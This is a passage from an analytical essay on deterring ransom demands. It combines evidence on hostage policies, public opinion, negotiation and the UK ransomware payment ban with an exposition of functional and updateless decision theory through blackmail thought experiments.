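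Effective policing can also keep kidnappings rare. Families in the United States routinely pay ransoms to ordinary criminals, yet kidnapping for ransom is rare there because the police usually catch the kidnappers and the courts punish them severely. Political kidnappings and embassy takeovers declined abroad when governments had been refusing demands, but those governments had also been destroying the groups responsible and fortifying embassies. According to HSToday's *A 50-year-old terrorist innovation is still creating life and death dramas*, the decline strengthened the belief that refusal worked.

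### What refusing costs the hostages

The evidence on what happens after a kidnapping is more consistent. Mertes analysed international hostage-takings between 1982 and 2005 and found fewer casualties where the authorities conceded, even if they met only part of the demands. In Loertscher and Milton's data, jihadists killed 47% of their American hostages and 32% of their British ones, compared with 12% of non-American Western hostages. New America found that jihadists had freed eight in ten hostages from the European Union, but one in three Britons and one in four Americans.

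These differences are not all due to policy. The United States and the United Kingdom were at war with many of the captors, and the Islamic State may have chosen some Americans in order to kill them. France is a useful case because outcomes there can be compared before and after a change in policy. New America's researchers found that more French hostages died after the government moved towards refusing concessions in 2010.

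Whether refusing to concede saves lives depends heavily on what causes these deaths, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a policy of conceding leads to 100 kidnappings and 12 of the hostages die. If conceding increases kidnappings by the estimated 87%, a policy of refusing would reduce them to 53, but if 47% of those hostages died, there would be 25 deaths. Refusal would spare 47 people from captivity, but 13 more hostages would die. It would save lives only if fewer than about 22% of the 53 hostages died.

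The calculation attributes the whole gap between 12% and 47% to policy, which surely overstates the harm of refusing to pay. It also leaves out anyone the terrorists later kill using the ransom money. Jenkins suggests thinking of a ransom as the number of AK-47s it would buy. But the comparison shows that a policy can deter a large share of kidnappings and still lead to more hostage deaths than it prevents.

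### Whether the public wants the rule kept

If voters hold a government to its pledge, as Laster suggested, their support for refusing to pay has to be firm. Mertes and colleagues tested that support in three online studies with Americans.

In the first study, 301 people rated the statement that the government should never concede to terrorist demands on a scale from 1 to 7. They were told only that terrorists abduct people and threaten to kill them. The average rating was 4.96, moderately in favour. When they explained their answers, about a third mentioned deterring further attacks, but 43% thought the government should weigh each case, which is incompatible with a rule of always refusing.

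The second study randomly assigned 417 people to hear that concessions make a safe release more likely, that concessions encourage more kidnappings, both, or neither. Support averaged 5.50 among those who heard neither and 4.46 among those who heard only about the safe release. Hearing only about future kidnappings made almost no difference, at 5.46, probably because people already expected them.

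The third study presented 829 people with a case in which terrorists known for keeping their agreements were holding a journalist and would kill him unless the government paid $1 million. Average support for never conceding was only 4.06, close to the middle of the scale. It was 4.32 among people who read that the terrorists would probably spend the money on further attacks, and 3.79 among those who read that they would spend it on their communities. The researchers also varied the results of a poll in the story. Participants thought paying was more appropriate when the poll showed that most of the public wanted to save lives than when it showed that most wanted to refuse, but their support for the general policy did not change significantly.

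The participants leaned liberal, and support was higher among older and more conservative people, so the country as a whole may support refusal more than these averages suggest. The third study was also not a controlled comparison with the other two, so its lower support may have other causes. Still, people seem readier to endorse refusal in general than when they have a particular hostage in mind and good reason to think that payment would free him. Voters were supposed to prevent the time-inconsistency in Lapan and Sandler's model, but here they seem to show it themselves.

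### Haggling instead of refusing

Private insurers have found another way to make kidnapping less profitable. Anja Shortland, an economist who wrote a book on the ransom business, explains in The Conversation that companies that insure staff in dangerous countries also receive training and expert negotiation advisers. The advisers tell companies never to accept a demand at once, because a kidnapper who is quickly offered a million dollars will conclude that the company will pay much more.

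Kidnappers keep pressing for more until holding the hostage longer would cost them more than it is likely to add to the ransom. The victim's side can therefore set a limit well below what it could pay, hide the rest, and keep saying that there is no more money. Many kidnappers then settle for a small fraction of their first demand. The victim's side aims for a ransom that barely covers the kidnappers' costs for the kidnapping and the negotiation.

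If the kidnapper in the earlier example expects a ransom of $25,000 instead of $100,000, the chance of payment he needs rises from 27% to 86%. A low ransom therefore deters a kidnapper who has any real doubt that he will be paid, and unlike a refusal rule, it still lets the family buy the hostage back.

Shortland cites Somalia as evidence that the size of ransoms matters. For decades, pirates there hijacked a few ships a year and released the crews after some months for low six-figure sums. When nervous negotiators began offering millions for faster releases, piracy grew until it threatened world trade. By contrast, she reports that professional negotiators bring more than 97% of hostages home safely, and that most insured cases end within a week.

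The 97% is not comparable with the figures for terrorist hostages, since insurers deal mainly with kidnappers who want money. A captor who wants a prisoner released, or a video of an execution, has no use for a small ransom. The method also requires a limit that the kidnapper believes in, so it does not fully avoid the problem of commitment. But if he doubts the limit, the negotiation only takes longer, whereas a family with an unbreakable refusal rule may lose the hostage if he doubts the rule.

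### Laws against paying

Some states have tried to force private people to refuse ransom demands. Italy allowed the authorities to freeze the assets of a kidnapped person's family, and both Italy and Colombia outlawed ransom payments for a time. Jenkins saw "little apparent effect" from these measures. He argues that such laws may only lead people to negotiate in secret, and that many people would find it repugnant to prosecute parents for saving their child.

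That reluctance undermines the penalty, since a fine deters only families who expect to be prosecuted. In the United States, a White House official threatened James Foley's parents with prosecution while they were trying to free their son, yet no American has ever faced charges for paying a ransom. A freeze is stronger because it doesn't depend on punishing anyone afterwards. But its effect is hard to measure because it discourages families from going to the police, so reported kidnappings could fall even if actual kidnappings did not.

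### The British ban on ransomware payments

Public bodies are easier to bind to a no-ransom rule than families, and the British government is now trying to bind them. Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts or steals an organisation's data so that criminals can demand money for it. On 3 December 2026, the government announced in the Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* (2026) that it would ban schools, councils, hospitals and operators of critical infrastructure, such as power stations, from paying. The Cabinet Office gives the same reason as the theory, that criminals will not attempt attacks that cannot bring them any money.

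The government opened a consultation on the proposal in January 2025 and confirmed its plan that July. According to Mondaq's *The UK's Ransomware Strategy*, 72% of respondents supported a ban and 60% expected it to deter attacks. In 2026 the idea seemed to have stalled, and Computer Weekly's *Ransomware bans won’t stop ransomware. Resilience might* noted that it was missing from the King's Speech, which sets out the government's planned laws. Ministers now intend to include it in the National Security Bill. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Plans Ransomware Payment Ban and Mandatory Reporting For Firms* notes that they have given no timetable and that their announcement did not explain how the ban would be enforced, although the BBC has reported that there will be fines. As of early December 2026, the ban is not in force, so nobody can have measured its effect.

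Ransomware gangs are likely to be harder to deter than the kidnapper in the example, because each attack costs them little. If an attack costs $10,000 and the ransom is $500,000, the attack is profitable on average whenever the chance of payment exceeds 2%. Help Net Security's *UK to ban ransomware payments for public sector, critical infrastructure orgs* (2026) cites figures from Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, showing that fewer than 30% of victims paid in 2025. That rate is the lowest on record but still far above 2%.

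Many gangs also attack whichever systems they can get into. At a workshop the defence think tank RUSI held in early 2025 for 38 people, mostly senior industry figures, some therefore doubted that a ban would reduce attacks much. They added that British victims probably make up less than a tenth of the world total. A gang that does choose its targets can switch to private companies, which will still be allowed to pay. Medium and large companies will only have to report attacks within 72 hours and disclose any ransom they pay, according to Deutschlandfunk's *In Großbritannien sollen Lösegeldzahlungen öffentlicher Einrichtungen verboten werden* (2026).

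The ban will be hardest to uphold when an attack locks a hospital out of its patient records. Respondents to the consultation disagreed about exemptions. As with the school full of hostages, an exemption would let gangs know whom to target, but patients might die without one.

Even once the ban is in force, its effect will be hard to isolate. Ransomware payments worldwide had already fallen for two years in a row, to about $820 million in 2025, so a further fall would be weak evidence that the ban worked. Many British public bodies already had policies against paying. Larger companies will also have to report attacks they might once have concealed, so the official count could rise even if actual attacks fall.

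## How functional decision theory refuses without a prior commitment

Families and governments that refuse ransom demands usually need something to hold them to it, such as a penalty, a frozen account or a statute. Under functional decision theory (FDT), a target can refuse without any of these. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute developed FDT as a rival to causal and evidential decision theory, and Schwarz used his story of Donald and Stormy to criticise it. Someone who follows FDT chooses the output of her decision procedure that would have the best results, taking into account every place where anyone runs or predicts that procedure.

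### One calculation in two places

Suppose a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both multiply 48 by 17, and both show 816. Neither affects the other, but anyone who imagines the Paris calculator working properly and showing a different answer has to imagine the Tokyo one showing it too, because both compute the same function.

Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence. It holds between two events that both depend on the output of the same function. A coincidental similarity isn't enough. If both calculators happen to be pink, painting the one in Paris green would leave the one in Tokyo pink.

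To predict accurately on Monday what a family would do with a ransom note on Friday, a kidnapper has to go through roughly the same reasoning as the family. Under causal decision theory, the family treats Monday's prediction as a fact it can no longer affect. Under functional decision theory, it treats the prediction and its own choice as two results of one calculation, although Friday's choice does not cause Monday's prediction.

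CDT and FDT give different answers in Schwarz's version of the prisoner's dilemma. The police are holding a woman and her clone, who cannot communicate. If both confess, each serves five years, and if both stay silent, each serves one. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other serves ten years. Under CDT, the woman should confess, because confessing shortens her own sentence whatever her clone does. The clone reasons identically, so they both serve five years. Under FDT, she reasons that her clone follows the same procedure, so either both will confess or neither will. She stays silent and serves one year.

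The predictor does not have to run a copy of the agent. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, a defence of FDT that Soares wrote with the philosopher Ben Levinstein, allows for one that looks up her choice in a reliable appointment book. The entry only has to be one that would have been different if she had decided differently.

The same paper gives a case where this condition fails. In Newcomb's problem, a player can take a sealed box alone or take both it and a visible $1,000. A predictor has put $1,000,000 in the sealed box only if it expected her to leave the $1,000. A follower of FDT normally leaves the $1,000. But suppose 99% of blue-eyed people take both, and the predictor bases its prediction only on eye colour. The player's reasoning then makes no difference to the prediction, so a blue-eyed follower of FDT also takes both.

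A kidnapper who cannot tell families apart, and guesses whether one will pay from how many in the town usually do, is like the predictor who goes by eye colour. One family's reasoning doesn't affect his guess, so a family that follows FDT should pay him. The exception is a town where many families reason the same way, because their shared decision would change how many pay.

### The rule in symbols

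All three theories rank acts by expected value, but they use different probabilities to calculate it. Let x be what the agent has observed, a an act available to her, o a possible outcome and U(o) its value. The sums run over all possible outcomes.

EDT: Σ P(o | x, a) × U(o)

CDT: Σ P(o | x, do(a)) × U(o)

FDT: Σ P(o | do(F(x) = a)) × U(o)

Under EDT, she treats the act as evidence and asks how likely each outcome is, given that she performs it. The "do" in the other two formulas comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. To evaluate do(a), she sets her act to a in her model of the world, updates everything the act would cause, and leaves the rest unchanged.

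In the last formula, F is her decision procedure and F(x) is its output when she has observed x. For each act a, she sets that output to a and updates everything that depends on it, including other people's predictions. She then performs the act with the highest total. *Cheating Death in Damascus* summarizes the rule as "Intervene on your algorithm, not on your action". *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) describes FDT as a version of CDT in which the agent chooses a decision rule instead of a single act and considers logical instead of physical effects.

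The position of x, the observation, matters as much as the position of "do". Under CDT and EDT, a family that has received a ransom note takes the note as given and compares what could happen next. Under FDT, the note is an input to the family's decision procedure. The family asks what that procedure should output when given a ransom note, and whether anyone sends a note may depend on the answer.

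### Mechanical Blackmail

Yudkowsky and Soares apply the rule to a case called Mechanical Blackmail. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both himself and his target. He has written a program that, when started, sends the target a letter and then publishes the information unless the target wires him $1,000 within 24 hours. Publication would cost each of them $1,000,000, and he cannot stop the program once it is running. He doesn't want to incriminate himself, so he starts it only if he predicts that the target will pay, and his predictions are perfect.

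This blackmailer is a responsive threatener who uses the first of Ellsberg's techniques, binding himself irrevocably. The target cannot hope he is bluffing, because refusing is certain to bring about the harm.

Once the letter arrives, a target who follows CDT sees that paying will cost her $1,000 and refusing $1,000,000, so she pays. A target who follows EDT also pays, because refusing would be evidence that she will lose the $1,000,000. The blackmailer can predict both decisions, so he starts the program against both.

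Either of these targets would gladly have bound herself to refuse if she had foreseen the blackmail. A device that guaranteed her refusal would have been worth up to $1,000 to her, provided she installed it before the blackmailer made his prediction. Installing it after the letter arrived would leave her worse off.

A target who follows FDT instead compares what happens under each possible output of her decision procedure. If the procedure outputs "pay" when given the letter, the blackmailer predicts this, starts the program and gets his $1,000. If it outputs "refuse", he predicts that and leaves her alone.

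| Theory the target follows, letter in hand | Value of paying | Value of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | −$1,000 | −$1,000,000 |
| EDT | −$1,000 | −$1,000,000 |
| FDT | −$1,000 | $0 |

She therefore refuses, and the $1,000,000 never enters her comparison, because a perfect predictor never starts the program against someone who would refuse.

She uses the letter in her hand to determine which output of her procedure to choose, but she doesn't assume it would have arrived whatever she was going to do. With a perfect predictor, a target who would refuse never receives a letter, so she can never read one and refuse.

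CDT, like FDT, requires the target to imagine something impossible. When she considers refusing, she imagines that the blackmailer predicted she would pay, although by stipulation he is never wrong. The theories differ on whether she should hold fixed the letter or the accuracy of the prediction.

### When the blackmailer can be wrong

A target who would refuse receives a blackmail letter only if the blackmailer wrongly expects payment. Let e be the probability that he makes this mistake about such a target, and assume that he always blackmails those who would pay. Paying then costs $1,000 and refusing has an expected cost of e × $1,000,000, so the two costs are equal when e is 0.1%.

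A follower of FDT refuses if the error rate is 0.09%, because refusing then costs $900 on average, but pays if it is 0.11%, because refusing then costs $1,100. Yudkowsky and Soares say she pays at 0.011%, but by their own arithmetic refusing would then cost only $110, so the figure is probably a misprint for 0.11%.

Suppose the blackmailer considers 10,000 targets and his error rate is 0.09%. Together the targets lose $10,000,000 if they would all pay, but $9,000,000 if they would all refuse, because he then blackmails only nine of them, by mistake. Each of those nine has a real letter, knows that the blackmailer has misjudged her, and could save $999,000 by paying. Under FDT she should still refuse, and Schwarz calls this recommendation insane.

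The margin is small because the demand is much smaller than the harm, and the same ratio limited the usefulness of a refusal rule. In the kidnapping example, the demand was a tenth of the harm, so a family that follows FDT would refuse as long as kidnappers wrongly expected payment from fewer than 10% of the families that would refuse.

The assumption that he blackmails everyone who would pay also favours refusal. Let b be the probability that someone who would pay receives a letter, D the demand and H the harm. A follower of FDT refuses if

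e × H < b × D.

If the blackmailer has damaging information about only half of those who would pay, but is as likely as before to blackmail someone who would refuse, paying costs $500 on average, and the break-even error rate falls from 0.1% to 0.05%. If he has information about only half of each group, both e and b fall by half and the decision stays the same. The decision therefore depends on how much less likely the threat becomes because the target would refuse, which can't be determined from the accuracy of the blackmailer's predictions alone.

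### XOR Blackmail

*Cheating Death in Damascus* discusses another blackmail case, XOR Blackmail, in which followers of EDT pay and followers of CDT or FDT refuse. The case is named after the logical operation "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two statements is true.

A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts how she would respond to a letter asking for $1,000. He sends the letter only if there are no termites and she will pay, or there are termites and she will not. The letter explains all this. She receives it and has to decide whether to pay.

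Under EDT, she should pay. Once she has the letter, paying would prove that the house is sound and refusing would prove that it is infested, and the good news is worth more than $1,000 to her. Under CDT, she should refuse, because paying won't change whether the house has termites.

A follower of FDT also refuses, although she grants that her decision affects when the predictor writes to her. If her procedure outputs "pay", he writes only when she has no termites, and if it outputs "refuse", he writes only when she has them. Her decision therefore affects whether a letter would be evidence of termites, but not whether she has them.

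Suppose the predictor investigates 1,000 houses and 100 of them have termites. If all the owners would pay, he sends letters to the 900 whose houses have none and collects $900,000. If they would all refuse, he sends letters to the 100 whose houses have termites and collects nothing. The number of infested houses is the same either way. Even a follower of EDT can see this before any letter arrives, so at that point she would spend up to $900 to stop herself from paying later.

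Unlike a kidnapper, the predictor does not threaten to cause harm, since he did not bring the termites and will not send more if she refuses. He makes money by choosing when to send good news to people who will pay for it. A refusal rule that covered only threats would therefore not cover his letter.

| Theory | Mechanical Blackmail | XOR Blackmail | Would she pay to bind herself beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|
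| EDT | Pays | Pays | In both cases |
| CDT | Pays | Refuses | Only in Mechanical Blackmail |
| FDT | Refuses | Refuses | In neither case |

### Acting as one would have committed to act

The last column of the table reflects one of the main arguments for FDT. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, which describes a forerunner of FDT, Yudkowsky (2010) asked when a follower of CDT would want to bind herself in advance. She would want to in Newcomb's problem, because if she irrevocably resolves, before the predictor examines her, to leave the $1,000, her resolution causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the sealed box.

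He compared this with a case much like that of the smoker. A gene makes people likely both to chew gum and to die of throat abscesses, but chewing gum gives some protection against the abscesses. Among people with the gene, 89% of those who chew gum die, compared with 99% of those who don't. Among people without it, the figures are 8% and 11%. Resolving to give up gum would not change anyone's genes, so a follower of CDT has no reason to do it.

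Philosophers who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem often say that it has the same structure as the gum case. Yudkowsky objected that committing in advance helps in Newcomb's problem but not in the gum case. Mechanical Blackmail resembles Newcomb's problem in this respect, because a resolution made early enough would change what the blackmailer does. XOR Blackmail resembles the gum case, because no resolution would change whether the house has termites.

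Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to bind oneself to refuse, it is also rational to refuse predictably without being bound, because the blackmailer responds to what the target would do, whatever her reason for doing it. A follower of FDT therefore acts as she would have committed herself to act and needs no commitment device.

A follower of FDT avoids the expense of a commitment device, and she can refuse even a kind of threat she had never thought of. A family that relies on a trust or a penalty has to foresee the kidnapping and set one up in time, and an arrangement against kidnappers may not protect them from a blackmailer.

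She also refuses in some cases where a follower of CDT would see no point in committing. Suppose the blackmailer studied his target last week and has already predicted her response, and she learns of this today, before any letter arrives. Binding herself now is pointless under CDT, because it cannot affect last week's prediction. Under FDT, the prediction depends on what her decision procedure outputs, even though he made it earlier.

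But a reliable way of reasoning meets only one of the four conditions for deterrence, which is that the target is bound to refuse. The threatener must also learn that she would refuse, believe it and care about it. In Mechanical Blackmail, these three conditions are met because he predicts perfectly and wants to blackmail only those who would pay. A real kidnapper cannot inspect a family's reasoning, and anyone can claim to follow FDT, but he can read a statute or find out that a court has frozen an account. A family that follows FDT might therefore still use a commitment device to show him that it would refuse, even though it would have refused without one.

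### Supposing that a function has a different output

FDT also has a technical problem. To compare paying with refusing, the target has to suppose that her procedure outputs each in turn. But the procedure is a mathematical function, so if it outputs "refuse" when given the letter, it does so as necessarily as 48 × 17 equals 816. Supposing that it outputs "pay" means supposing something impossible, and nobody has satisfactorily explained what follows from such a supposition.

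Schwarz gives several reasons to think this is more than a missing detail. One is that in ordinary mathematics, anything follows from a false statement. To prove that there is no largest prime number, for example, a mathematician supposes that there is one, derives an absurdity and rejects the supposition. If the target reasons this way from the false statement "my procedure outputs 'pay'", she can conclude both that the blackmailer will write to her and that he won't, so she can't meaningfully compare paying with refusing.

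She might try to block these conclusions by keeping her belief in basic arithmetic and adding the false statement. Schwarz argues that her probabilities would then probably be incoherent, because she would be certain of axioms that rule out what she is supposing. This also affects the theoretical case for FDT, since Yudkowsky and Soares claim support from a theorem by the philosopher James Joyce that derives expected value maximisation from simpler principles of preference. Schwarz points out that the theorem requires coherent probabilities. It also requires that the agent performs an act in the scenario she uses to evaluate it, but a target who evaluates refusal under FDT mostly imagines never being blackmailed and so having nothing to refuse.

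It is also unclear how much else she should change in her supposition. A supposition about a mathematical function isn't limited to one time or place, and Schwarz asks whether she can hold the function's other outputs fixed. For example, if she imagines paying a blackmailer who wants $1,000, should she also imagine paying every kidnapper who wants $1,000,000? If so, she might refuse the blackmailer because of what paying kidnappers would cost her, even when paying him would be better considered on its own.

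One reply is that every theory of choice has the same difficulty. Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, argues that a good decision procedure always gives the same output for the same input. If refusing is best, the procedure will output "refuse", and paying was never possible. Yet the procedure can identify refusing as best only by calculating what would happen if it output "pay".

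Schwarz does not accept that CDT involves impossible suppositions. He says that when a follower of CDT considers taking one box, she imagines an ordinary situation in which her procedure leads her to do so. Topper's argument shows that anyone who deliberates must consider acts she will not perform, but not that she must suppose a mathematical falsehood to do this, since she could instead imagine being a slightly different person.

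Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people already reason about impossible things with some success. Mathematicians discuss what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its denial is presumably a contradiction. A target also needs to work out only how a particular prediction would change if her procedure had a different output. The comparison with mathematicians is less convincing once she has worked out what her procedure actually outputs, because mathematicians have no comparable practice of reasoning from the denial of a theorem they have just proved.

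They avoid the difficulty in the cases they discuss by assuming that the agent already has a correct map of what depends on her procedure. CDT also needs a map, showing what causes what, but Pearl has explained how to discover causes by observation and experiment, and nobody has done the same for logical dependence. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* concludes that FDT would need something like a formal theory of logical causality.

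Schwarz suggests a way to avoid impossible suppositions. The target could suppose that she is the kind of agent who refuses, which is an ordinary fact that could have been otherwise. This seems to be enough for Mechanical Blackmail, since the blackmailer cares only about what she would do. It is less clear that it would work for the clones, because one woman could have been a different kind of person without her clone being different too.

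*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) explores a way for a CDT agent to reach the same choices by changing her beliefs about which situation she is in. For example, a blackmail target might think she could be the blackmailer's mental model of her rather than the real person. If she would refuse and he predicts perfectly, only the model ever sees a letter, and its refusal causes him to leave the real target alone. The paper also proves that this approach has limits. If a small change in the agent's plans can abruptly change the predictor's behaviour, there is at least one problem whose best plan CDT cannot recommend under any theory of such beliefs that meets two basic conditions.

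In Mechanical Blackmail, the target does not need a general theory of impossible suppositions, because the description of the case tells her how the prediction depends on her choice. A family dealing with a real kidnapper has to work this out for itself. Suppose it faces a 12% chance of a kidnapping if its decision procedure outputs "pay". The ransom would be $100,000, and refusing to pay it would lead to a harm of $1,000,000. Paying then costs the family $12,000 on average. If outputting "refuse" would reduce the chance of a kidnapping to 1%, refusing costs $10,000 on average and the family should refuse. If it would reduce the chance only to 10%, refusing costs $100,000 on average and the family should pay.

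The right figure depends on how closely the kidnapper's guess follows the family's reasoning. A kidnapper who has heard some gossip about the family falls somewhere between one who runs a copy of its decision procedure and one who guesses from an unrelated trait, such as eye colour. *Cheating Death in Damascus* acknowledges that an imperfect imitation of someone's reasoning should still count to some degree, and that there is not yet a full theory of when two procedures are similar enough.

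## How updateless reasoning chooses a policy before the threat is observed

A follower of FDT who reads a ransom note asks what her decision procedure should output for that note. A follower of updateless decision theory (UDT) instead chooses a policy, which is a plan that assigns an act to every observation she might make. She chooses the policy that looks best from her beliefs before any observation, then acts on it whatever she observes. For example, a policy might be to refuse most ransom notes but pay a gang that always kills when refused.

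Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory in a 2009 post on the forum LessWrong. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) traces it to two ideas: choosing policies instead of acts, and considering the logical consequences of a decision procedure as well as the effects of an act. The philosopher David Gauthier had argued in 1994 for choosing whole policies. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham, 2010) independently proposed a theory similar to Dai's.

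### Scoring whole plans

The agent lists the policies open to her, scores each using her starting beliefs, and carries out the best. If a family can only pay or refuse, and all ransom notes look alike, there are two policies to compare. The list grows quickly with the number of situations the family can tell apart. Ten kinds of note with two possible answers to each give 2¹⁰, or 1,024, policies.

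In the notation used earlier for FDT, the score of a policy π is

Σ P(o | do(F = π)) × U(o),

where P now stands for the agent's probabilities before she has observed anything. The FDT formula set the output of her procedure F for one observation, x. This one sets all its outputs together. That answers one of Schwarz's questions about FDT, whether a target who imagines paying a blackmailer should also imagine paying every kidnapper, because each policy specifies what she does in both cases. The problem of impossible suppositions remains.

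Soares and Fallenstein illustrate the difference between acts and policies with a case they call counterfactual blackmail, which closely resembles Mechanical Blackmail. The target is an AI system that has grown rich by trading shares, and the blackmailer is a researcher who can predict its behavior perfectly from its source code. He has written a virus that, once released, will crash the market and cost each of them at least $150 million unless the system pays him $100 million within a day. He releases it only if he is quite sure the system will pay.

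A system that follows CDT pays once the virus is out, as the target does in Mechanical Blackmail, so the researcher attacks. But if asked beforehand what kind of trader to build for such a market, the same system would have recommended one that refuses to pay. Only its observation of the virus is new, since its preferences and its view of how the researcher chooses his victims have stayed the same.

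An updateless system scores the policy of paying at −$100 million and refusing at zero, so it chooses to refuse, and would refuse even after observing the virus. Soares and Fallenstein write that the system acts as if it can't tell whether it is really seeing the virus or is only part of the researcher's prediction.

They also argue that choosing policies can never do worse than choosing acts. An agent that chooses a policy can choose to respond to each observation exactly as CDT would, whereas an agent that reconsiders after every observation cannot stick to a plan that has come to look bad. But the argument holds only on average, as judged by the agent's starting beliefs. If the researcher mistakenly attacks a system that refuses to pay, that system loses at least $50 million more than if it had paid.

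### Blaming the theory or the missing lock

Someone who thinks the system should pay can reply that it reasoned correctly but had no way to bind itself. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne defended this view in 2004, using puzzles that involve no blackmailer. In one of them, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve faster and faster, finishing within two minutes. The whole apple is worth 1 to her, and each piece is worth its share of that. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, God expels her from Eden and she loses 10.

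No single piece affects whether the total is infinite, so Eve does better by accepting each one, whatever she does about the others. She therefore accepts them all and ends up 9 worse off than if she had eaten nothing. If she could bind herself to stop after 100 pieces, she would eat nearly the whole apple and stay in Eden. Arntzenius and his colleagues concluded that Eve is not irrational and that "certain situations exploit rational agents who are unable to self-bind".

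Under what Meacham calls the Binding Principle, a counterintuitive result does not count against a theory if the theory gives that result only for agents who cannot bind themselves. On this view, a family that pays a ransom has made no mistake, and its misfortune shows only that it would have benefited from a way to bind itself beforehand, such as a trust or a frozen account.

He rejects the principle because a situation with a binding device in it is a different situation, with more options. To say that Eve would have been fine with such a device is to say that she would have been fine somewhere else. He does accept a weaker excuse, that a theory is not at fault for a bad result that no theory could avoid without binding. But some theories do avoid these results, including his own, which he calls cohesive decision theory. It scores a complete plan S by

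Σ ic(w : S) × iu(w),

where w is a possible course of events, ic(w : S) is the agent's initial degree of belief in w on the supposition that she follows S, and iu(w) is the value she initially put on it. She then does whatever the best plan says. She needs no unusual willpower, and she need not have made the plan in advance.

The Binding Principle also protects CDT less well than it protects EDT. If a predictor studied someone's family and made its prediction before she was born, nothing she does, including binding herself, can cause a different prediction. Meacham uses such a case to show that followers of CDT can still do badly even with a perfect binding device.

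Before a kidnapping, this dispute makes no practical difference to most families, because both sides think a family should bind itself if it can do so easily and in time. They disagree about what a family should do if it didn't bind itself and has now received a ransom note.

### Two features that FDT combines

Under FDT, that family should refuse to pay. FDT differs from CDT in two ways, but only one of them leads to this refusal. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* separates the two. An ordinary causal graph has a node for each thing that can vary and arrows from causes to effects. A mechanised graph pairs each of these nodes with a second one, which represents the mechanism that determines how the first responds to its causes. In the kidnapping game, the family's payment is an ordinary node, and the family's decision rule is the mechanism for that node. Arrows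 run from the rule to the kidnapper's prediction, from the prediction to the ransom note, and from the note to the payment.

Under CDT, the family considers changing the payment and holds everything earlier in the graph fixed. To be updateless, it must consider changing the rule instead and also stop taking the note as given. If it considers a rule of refusal but still assumes the note has arrived, the rule can no longer prevent the note, and refusing costs $1,000,000 again.

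FDT also departs from CDT by using subjunctive dependence, under which a change of rule can affect a clone's decision as well as the things the rule causes. The paper combines the two features with EDT's practice of treating a decision as evidence, which yields six theories.

It compares them on the prisoner's dilemma with a clone and on a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. One box holds $1,000. The predictor has put $1,000,000 in the other only if it expected the player to leave the $1,000 on seeing the larger sum. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, players who would take both boxes win $11,000 on average, and players who would leave the $1,000 win $990,010 on average.

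| Theory | On seeing the $1,000,000 | With a clone |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | Takes both | Confesses |
| EDT | Takes both | Stays silent |
| FDT, but taking observations as given | Takes both | Stays silent |
| Updateless CDT | Leaves the $1,000 | Confesses |
| Updateless EDT | Leaves the $1,000 | Stays silent |
| FDT | Leaves the $1,000 | Stays silent |

Refusing after a threat has arrived, like leaving the visible $1,000 in the transparent Newcomb problem, requires the agent to choose without treating her observation as given. Updateless CDT chooses its policy this way, so it refuses in counterfactual blackmail even though it has no notion of logical dependence.

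In a variant that Soares and Fallenstein call retro blackmail, being updateless is not enough. The researcher has a copy of the system's original code. Before he decides whether to attack, the system gets a chance to rewrite itself so that it can never pay. The system would benefit from doing this, because the researcher could predict the rewrite from the original code and would then not attack.

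Under CDT, however, the system reasons that the attacker's prediction comes from a copy it cannot influence. If the copy would decline to rewrite itself, the attack will come anyway, and the system will want to be able to pay. If it is sure that the copy would decline, it would give up $49 million to avoid rewriting itself. Updateless CDT has the same weakness because, even by the system's starting beliefs, its policy does not cause the copy to do anything, so a policy of refusing seems to offer no protection.

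UDT refuses because it takes logical dependence into account. Soares and Fallenstein describe a version that searches for mathematical proofs. It ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst: losing nothing, losing $100 million and losing $150 million. Starting with the best, it looks for a policy that provably leads to that outcome. Because the researcher attacks systems that pay, this version of UDT finds a proof that refusing leads to losing nothing but no such proof for paying, so it refuses.

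This version partly answers the objection that anything follows from a false supposition about one's own output. Suppose the program could prove that it will never output "pay". From that it could also prove that paying costs nothing, and it would then output "pay", contradicting its own proof. So if arithmetic is consistent, the program cannot find such a proof and be misled by it. However, no real computer could carry out the search, because it requires determining whether a proof exists at all. This version also cannot handle chance, and the original problem may return once the program has to assign probabilities to outcomes.

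Updateless EDT may avoid the difficulty. It treats having a certain decision rule as evidence of what will happen, so it needs only a record of how agents with different rules have fared. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* says it is probably an adequate substitute for FDT, since the two seem to disagree only on problems that some philosophers think are badly defined, such as the smoker's gene. For kidnapping, the record would show whether families known to refuse become victims less often than families known to pay. The conflicting studies of national ransom policies suggest that even this would be hard to establish.

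### When new evidence should change the answer

An agent's prior is what she believes before any observation. Suppose the family's prior is that 2% of potential threats come from unresponsive threateners, all of whom will kill the hostage if the family refuses. The other 98% come from responsive threateners, who can tell what the family's policy is. Refusing then costs 2% of $1,000,000, or $20,000 per potential threat, while paying costs $100,000, so the family adopts a policy of refusing.

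If a ransom note arrives anyway, it must have come from an unresponsive threatener, and the hostage will die if the family refuses. The updateless family still refuses, because it already gave this case a weight of 2% when it chose the policy.

Now suppose the family reads that 40% of threateners are unresponsive. At that rate, refusing costs $400,000 per potential threat, and a family choosing a policy from scratch would pay. Whether the updateless family changes its answer depends on where the figure comes from and how its policy handles such figures.

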